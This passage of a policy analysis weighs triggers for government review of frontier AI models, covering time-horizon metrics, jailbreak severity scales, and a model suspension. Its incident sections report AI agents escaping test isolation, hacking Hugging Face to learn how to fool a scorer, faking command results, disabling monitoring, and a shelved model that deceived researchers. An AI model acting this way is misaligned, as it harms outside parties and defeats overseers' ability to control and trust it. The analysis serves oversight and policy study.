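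Opponents can also point to the drawbacks for medicine. Claude Fable 5 originally switched to a weaker model on many harmless biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and test results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the updated model still refused to help with work such as virology and toxicology, which has both medical and harmful uses.

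That harm to research came from safeguards, and a government could review a model without requiring any. But a developer that expects a review may add stricter filters as a precaution. Vetted access can reduce the harm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Small laboratories may find the application harder than large ones do.

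The case for adding biology seems stronger, provided that the trigger leads only to a review. Officials could select a model if it matches experts on written tests and its developer cannot rule out that it would give meaningful help with a known biological weapon. Regular laboratory trials, run separately from any launch, could then show whether that threshold is too low. Open-weight models should be reviewed before release.

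## Agent performance, internal use and incidents as triggers

Cyber and biology tests each cover one kind of harm. Another possible trigger for review is how much a model can do on its own in any subject. Leading models now often work as agents, which take many steps towards a goal with little human help. Officials could also review a model because of something it has already done, even if its developer uses it only inside the company.

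### Measuring how long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. It does not measure how long a model can run unsupervised. A model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

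METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

1. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as a four-hour task.
2. It gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task.
3. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

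The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical model with a 16-hour horizon and k equal to 1, the formula predicts 80% success on four-hour tasks and 33% on 32-hour tasks. The model would reach 95% only on tasks shorter than about 50 minutes. A trigger based on time horizons therefore needs a specified success rate as well as a task length.

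GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon is a poor predictor of whether it will complete any particular task.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the latest model it lists, on May 8, 2026, and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had no figure for GPT-5.5. The measure was therefore becoming unreliable for the strongest models while the White House was drafting its order.

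Even below 16 hours, the margin of error is wide. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions. A measured horizon of 8 hours could therefore mean anything from 4 to 16 hours. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February for cyber tasks, that range would cover more than nine months of progress.

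The fitted curve can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

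Another critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, objects that the error margins for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The overlap is a less serious problem than it seems, because both models attempted the same tasks and some of the error affects them alike. METR can often rank two models more confidently than it can estimate how capable either one is, but a fixed threshold depends on that estimate.

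### High scores and usable work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. The research group Epoch AI tested this more directly with tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In October it gave six models 11 of these tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

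Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

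Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, but the result fits what is known about benchmarks. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the test.

Officials should take only limited comfort from the gap. Hacking resembles a benchmark in that an attack either works or it doesn't, and the model can keep trying until one does. A model that writes mediocre research reports may still be very good at breaking into networks. The gap is better evidence about how well models do AI research, where judgement matters more.

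### Models that do AI research

AI research deserves separate attention because a model that does it well could help produce a stronger one before anyone outside the company has examined the original. Public tests of this ability are still limited. METR's tasks include RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial benchmark with a category for "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI work that improves AI. The benchmark has 206 tasks across 11 subjects, or about 19 per subject.

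Developers know things about their models that these tests can't show. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

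Anthropic based that estimate on ratings from its own models. This calls for some caution because Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, although judging who led a piece of work is a different task from judging its quality. The trend is probably more reliable than the estimate itself, if the rating method stayed the same.

A 26% share also doesn't mean that research goes 26% faster. If Claude finished its share instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the same work would take 74% of the time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because supervising Claude takes time and experiments have to wait for computing power, or higher if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead.

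### What score would justify a review

Autonomy matters for review because it multiplies other dangers. It does no harm by itself, as when an agent handles a company's invoices for a week without help. But an attacker who has to supervise each attempted break-in for an hour can make 40 attempts in a 40-hour week, while one who needs only five minutes for each can make 480. Autonomy also speeds up AI development, which gives officials and defenders less time to prepare for the next model.

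An autonomy threshold would cover every useful model. Customers pay for agents that can finish long tasks, so each new leading model will have a longer time horizon than the last. A two-hour threshold would have covered GPT-5 more than a year ago. A threshold above 16 hours would exclude more models, but METR's tasks can't reliably show which ones exceed it.

That objection seems to rule out using a time horizon as the only trigger for review before release, but a time horizon could still adjust another trigger. For example, officials might lower the cyber score that triggers review if a model can also work for long periods, since one attacker could then run many attacks at once.

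AI research is a better reason to review how a developer uses a model internally. No evidence shows that 25% or 50% is the right share, and the companies would not all count it the same way. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is reason enough for officials to ask how the company supervises that work and protects the model from theft. They could do so without delaying a product.

### The Hugging Face incident

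The clearest example of danger before release came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model trained to be highly persistent. Only a few staff used the research model, and OpenAI says it never intended to release it. Both models ran without the safeguards on the public versions of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded private code and data.

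The test's designers had mistakenly included some impossible tasks, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version did not make the check that the agents were trying to evade.

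In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the internal model.

OpenAI's account shows several earlier chances to stop the agents:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
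| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the hacking test, but the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over a shared internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| July 19 | Another alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI |
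| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI therefore learned of the break-in a week after it ended. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

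### Models without a release date

The 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 depends on a release date, and a model that its developer never plans to release doesn't have one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, after working closely with officials on the launch. On July 8, agents running mainly on a different model, which a release-based trigger would not have selected, had begun to reach the internet.

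Incidents with internal models can also give early warning about products. On July 19, agents using another internal model gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's computing systems. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September, although the two had different later training. Officials reviewing Astra would have had good reason to ask about the internal model.

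The problem also arises outside tests. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

A similar escape could start from government computers during a review of internal models, because government testers also run hacking tests with safeguards reduced. Any agency that reviews such models needs containment at least as good as the developer's, and better than OpenAI's, which was inadequate.

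### California's lawsuit

No federal rule required officials to examine the internal model before the incident, and state officials acted only afterwards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up profits from the practices.

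The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and the safeguards it has added since July, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

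The first point has some merit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping from test environments to cheat. But if the problem is common, that strengthens the case for industry-wide reporting rules. How common the problem is also has no bearing on the allegation that OpenAI withheld details.

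Officials are used to thinking about AI models as products. When 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, said the company had "released" an experimental model. OpenAI had not released the model, so a review trigger tied to release would have missed it.

### Incidents as triggers

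An incident trigger would cover internal models and would not require anyone to design the right test beforehand. Its weakness is that some of the harm may already have happened. Counting smaller incidents as triggers can reduce that problem. If OpenAI had been required to report the June 27 alert within 72 hours, officials would have known about it eight days before the agents set up the message board they used in the attack. The officials might have agreed with the on-call team that the test could continue, but they would have had the chance to object.

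The trigger would also depend on developers noticing and reporting what their agents do. A company with poor monitoring would record few incidents and could look safer than a careful rival. If every report led to a long review or a lawsuit, companies would have less reason to look for incidents. METR says it kept this in mind while editing its findings, because it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. A government could treat prompt reports leniently and keep its heaviest penalties for concealment.

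Officials could not fully review 80 incidents at one company. But they could ask for a short record of each and review a model when an agent enters an outside system without permission, interferes with monitoring, or repeats behaviour that the developer said it had fixed. The last condition would have applied in July. OpenAI changed the shared service on July 5 and 6, and by July 8 agents were using it to send messages again.

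California's reporting rules are mostly limited to severe harm, so they would miss many of these early warnings.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and failed alignment tests

Developers also test alignment, or whether a model follows its instructions and its developer's intentions. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned an October launch. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

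OpenAI made the costly decision to shelve the model without a government order, which counts in favour of leaving such judgements to developers. But a review tied to release would not cover a shelved model. The company can still use it for its own research, where the model's tendency to exceed instructions may matter just as much. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and a reviewer would want to know what had changed between the two.

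A failed alignment test is therefore a sensible trigger, though it has the same drawback as incident reports. A company that sets hard tests will fail more of them, so punishing failure would encourage easier tests. Officials could avoid some of this by requiring a minimum set of tests and responding to a failure first by discussing the results with the developer. They should also ask about failures the developer fixed before launch, because training can stop a behaviour in the test without stopping it in every other situation.

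### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models are increasingly able to recognise them. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 4% of real tasks, recognises three-quarters of tests, and never exceeds its instructions in the tests it recognises. Testers would see the behaviour in only 1% of tests. In 100 tests, they would have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 98% if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real tasks.

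A model's recognition that it is being tested does less damage to tests of ability. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it is able to do so, whether or not it knows that the network is a simulation. A high score is therefore good evidence of danger, but a low score is only weak evidence of safety because the model might have held back.

Testers need to check high scores for cheating. In July, OpenAI's agents found a way to produce correct answers to tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and they tampered with the record of their work. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked command results, although these were small trials and easy to notice. Testers should keep records that the agent cannot edit, and read a sample of the work behind the score.

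The scores can still serve as triggers. A bad result is enough to start a review, which should also remain possible after a good result, especially if the developer's logs show the model behaving differently in ordinary use.

### What a government would have to be told

Officials can't see most of this from outside a company. To use these triggers, they would need a developer to report:

- when it starts using a model more capable than any it has released, and which systems that model can reach without human approval
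- how much of its AI research its models lead, how it measures this and how much faster the work has become
- incidents in which agents leave a test environment, enter someone else's systems or interfere with monitoring
- failed alignment tests, including those on models it decides not to release.

They would also need a way to check the answers. METR's investigation shows that outside access can be very useful, but that a developer may choose to give little of it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and questions they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, and there was so much material that they had to rely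 on AI agents to read most of it.

Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to these limits, and one proposed compulsory investigations of incidents above a set severity. Compulsory investigation seems right for cases like this one. A government investigator would need to choose which period and questions to investigate, see the original logs and test the model in a secure facility. The logs would contain some of the company's most valuable secrets, so the investigator should examine them on the company's premises where possible.

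## Red-team findings and jailbreaks as triggers

Most of the tests described so far measured models with their safeguards off, but customers use them with the safeguards on. A review trigger can be based on tests of either version. It can also be based on what red-teamers find, because a good enough jailbreak lets customers use the model as if its safeguards were off.

### One model, two results

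On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, while a small group of organisations that defend important software received Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

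Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would get very different results from the same cyber test. In Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the steps that lead to a full exploit. The classifiers flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts, and Opus 4.8, which takes over flagged requests, scored 40%. A 50% threshold would therefore trigger review of Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, even though their parameters are identical. The gap was wider on a test of building attacks on the Firefox browser, where Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

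Testing the safeguarded version measures what most people can do with the model, and it rewards developers for good protection. But a developer can loosen a classifier without retraining the model, and a thief who copies the parameters can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic (2026) thinks that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biology skills without the safeguards, for example by theft, though it does not believe such states are making this a priority.

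Officials should decide whether to review a model based on what it can do without safeguards, then test the safeguards during the review. Fable 5 would then qualify for review because of what Mythos 5 can do, but strong safeguards could still justify a normal launch.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or software set-up that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. Such a jailbreak largely removes the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A narrow jailbreak is less useful to an attacker, because breaking into a company takes many steps and the safeguards may still block most of them.

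Anthropic also describes a "minor" jailbreak. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Someone who gets past a classifier may therefore only have gotten an answer to one of these probably harmless requests. Whether that counts as a jailbreak depends partly on the definition. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed success soon after the launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

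The word "universal" is also ambiguous. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, separates a jailbreak's breadth, meaning how many kinds of request it works on, from its "depth", meaning whether it works for a single question, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. UK AISI found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that was broad but shallow.

### What testers found before the launch

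| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions on finding and exploiting flaws, and sometimes several steps of an attack, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
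| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but nothing universal |

UK AISI was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. It warned that its results were interim and that the time it took was not a measure of the safeguards' strength relative to other models'. Even so, a government team made more progress in about two days than the private bug bounty's participants did in 2,000 submissions. The participants had worse tools, since they could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

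In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. According to the system card, people spent roughly that long in a public competition attacking Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. The result is therefore weaker evidence about Fable 5 than the announcement suggests.

There is good evidence that the safeguards had improved. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. The bug-bounty firm 0DIN reported that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). However, another of Anthropic's outside testers tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and none produced help with a cyberattack. Both results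 can be right if 0DIN's jailbreaks unlocked other kinds of content or were not public.

### Why a clean result proves little

No tester can try every possible prompt. Classifiers learn from examples to separate safe requests from dangerous ones, and CNAS points out that no model does this perfectly, so some dangerous requests will always be classified as safe.

The private bug bounty shows how much testers can miss even when they find no jailbreaks. If one attempt in 2,000 would succeed and attempts are independent, testers who make 2,000 attempts have a 37% chance of finding nothing, while attackers who make 10,000 have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since one new idea can make thousands of later attempts work, so finding nothing is even less reassuring.

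In January 2026, Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of its newest defences. The following month, UK AISI developed a stronger method for finding jailbreaks. In April, according to CNAS, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

The discovery of a jailbreak would be a poor trigger for review, because sooner or later someone would find one in every model, and for the same reason a model shouldn't be exempt just because nobody has found one yet. Officials need to know how much harm a particular jailbreak makes possible.

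### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for answering that question, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only hacking. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
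| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

The total determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, which can be none or "informational" (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

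If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, assessors cannot lower the calculated level but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists. The draft does not make clear whether they can also raise the level of a jailbreak with zero capability gain.

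The freedom to raise a level matters because adding up scores can hide an extreme one. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else gets the same total as one that scores 1 on all four criteria, though the person who found it may be able to do far more harm with it.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have helped attackers a lot. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

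A few days before Anthropic first outlined the scale, CNAS proposed four criteria of its own: universality, depth, "unlocks" (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak). CNAS's scale also gives a low rating to help that is already available. Its main addition is depth, which would be useful for a result like UK AISI's because Anthropic's criteria don't separately distinguish answering one question from carrying out a whole attack.

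### The Amazon finding

Days after the launch, US officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The report prompted the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline from June 12 until the end of the month. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

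Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, there was no capability gain and the finding was CJS-0.

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of software flaws, reached a similar view after Anthropic gave her the Amazon paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the Amazon paper shows ordinary defensive work. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so few people could check her judgement or Anthropic's.

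She also explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. A test that every model passes cannot show which one is best. Anthropic's replication is good evidence that the results in the report were not dangerous, but much weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could have drawn out of Fable 5, such as a flaw that weaker models would miss. A comparison on these flaws alone can't establish Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models.

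Anthropic trained a new classifier and says it blocks the technique in the report in more than 99% of cases. That figure does not show how well the classifier stops variations on the technique. An attacker might still get through by trying many times, though the repeated blocks could attract attention. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

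The fix supports Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, but slightly awkwardly, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. If Opus 4.8's weaker safeguards let a request through, the user gets much the same help from the older model. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. Moussouris has since criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" for keeping good tools from defenders.

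Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. These reports are useful evidence for the strength of the safeguards, but they do not show whether CAISI repeated the comparison with other models.

### Measuring risk against what is already available

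Anthropic's defence is based on marginal risk. If anyone can get the same help from a rival's model, restricting Fable 5 does little to protect the public. It also takes a useful tool away from defenders and penalises one company for something that all its competitors sell. This is a convincing argument against singling out one developer.

Comparing a model with others already available is a less convincing way to judge whether its risk is acceptable, because every release changes the comparison. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block flaw-finding beyond what other widely available models could do and, as a precaution, much of the flaw-finding they could do. In July, it released Claude Opus 5 with almost the same safeguards but allowed it to search source code for flaws. In September, it allowed this for all users of Fable 5.1.

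That decision may well have been right, since defenders need to find flaws too, but it changed what testers can count as a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic dismissed one because the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy now allowed.

A jailbreak's severity score also depends on which models are used for comparison. Anthropic compared Fable 5 partly with its own older models, so a company's past releases can make its next one look safer. It is unclear whether rival models are compared with their safeguards working or after a jailbreak. If UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had become public and been included in the comparison, one company's weak safeguards would have lowered the severity score of similar jailbreaks at every other company.

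Officials could deal with much of this by scoring each jailbreak twice, against the tools available now and against a fixed set, such as those available in January 2026. If a jailbreak scores high against both, the developer has created a new danger and should fix it. If it scores high only against the older tools, tools across the industry have become more capable, and action against one company would be unfair and probably useless. Officials could then help likely targets improve their defences, or set rules for all developers.

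The scale also involves a conflict of interest. Anthropic published it within weeks of a dispute over a finding that would score zero on it, and its named partners include other large AI developers. This does not make the criteria wrong, and the rule against lowering a score is a real constraint. But much still depends on which comparison models the developer chooses.

Anthropic has since applied the criteria to its own products. In September it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels, so the statement does not rule out a high-severity jailbreak.

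Outside support for the scale is harder to judge. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped draft it, but that doesn't commit them to using it, and CAISI praised Fable 5's safeguards rather than the scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says security practitioners should watch the proposal closely, and looks for lessons in CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. A flaw's basic CVSS score stays the same over time, so people can compare an old flaw with a new one. Anthropic's scores can be compared this way only if assessors also record the date and the tools they used as a baseline.

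### What independent replication would need

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each newly reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and judge their severity. To do this for the Amazon finding, the agencies would have needed the full report, Fable 5 with its original classifiers, and the versions of rival models available to customers. Developers would have to keep old versions of their safeguards, because testing the repaired version cannot show how serious the original problem was.

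The testers would also need harder flaws that none of the models had seen in training, and enough of them. If Fable 5 found 60% of these flaws and a rival found 50%, testers would need to try nearly 400 flaws on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gap of 80% to 40% would take fewer than 25 flaws per model. A small replication can therefore rule out a large advantage quickly, which may be enough for an urgent decision, but it can't show that two models are equally capable.

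Each model should get the same number of attempts and the same budget, and graders should not know which model produced the results. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an Italian study of three Claude models, used the same panel of five AI judges for every model and required at least four to agree that an attack had succeeded. A common standard prevents a developer from using a stricter definition of a successful attack for its own product.

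Testers should also check what people can do without the jailbroken model. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1, the testers obtained a working exploit only by combining its output with help from a less capable model. Anthropic said it expected weaker models to produce comparable results on their own. That is plausible, and giving the same testers only the weaker model would test it.

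A credible report of a jailbreak should be enough to start this kind of check, which could begin within days while the model stays on sale. Officials should move to a full review if the jailbreak is universal or gives attackers help they cannot get elsewhere. They could then publish the severity level and the comparison without revealing the method.

Government testers can do this faster if they already know the model and its safeguards. In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's earlier safeguards, and the company used the results to improve them. But UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It therefore could not find weaknesses in that model's safeguards for Anthropic to fix before launch.

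## When the developer disagrees: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak that Amazon reported would score zero on Anthropic's severity scale. The US government still responded by forcing two models off the market for 18 days. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much the finding mattered and had no agreed procedure for settling the question. At the time, Executive Order 14409 was ten days old and its framework was seven weeks away.

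### Quarrels before the launch

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which kept its models out of military work. A White House official said the dispute was unrelated to the events of June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

Anthropic and the government also disagreed over who could use Mythos Preview. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this. A source close to Anthropic says the developer withdrew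 the South Korean company's access promptly and without any such threat.

Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. If the report is correct, officials were already considering controls when Amazon's warning arrived.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday, June 9. Amazon's researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

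At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). None has published what it found, so the government may have had more evidence than Amazon's report. Anthropic understood that officials had received only one potential jailbreak.

Anthropic says the government called at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. In later calls, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things.

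A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, based on a copy of the letter, quotes its threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

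Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had shut down both models worldwide by about 10 pm. Its older models stayed available.

The letter's terms allowed Americans to keep using the models. But a US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) also reports that Lutnick had first called Amodei that day on President Trump's instructions. If the official is right, the worldwide shutdown was intended.

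### Eighteen days of controls

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday. That day more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse and the controls were still in place. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible.

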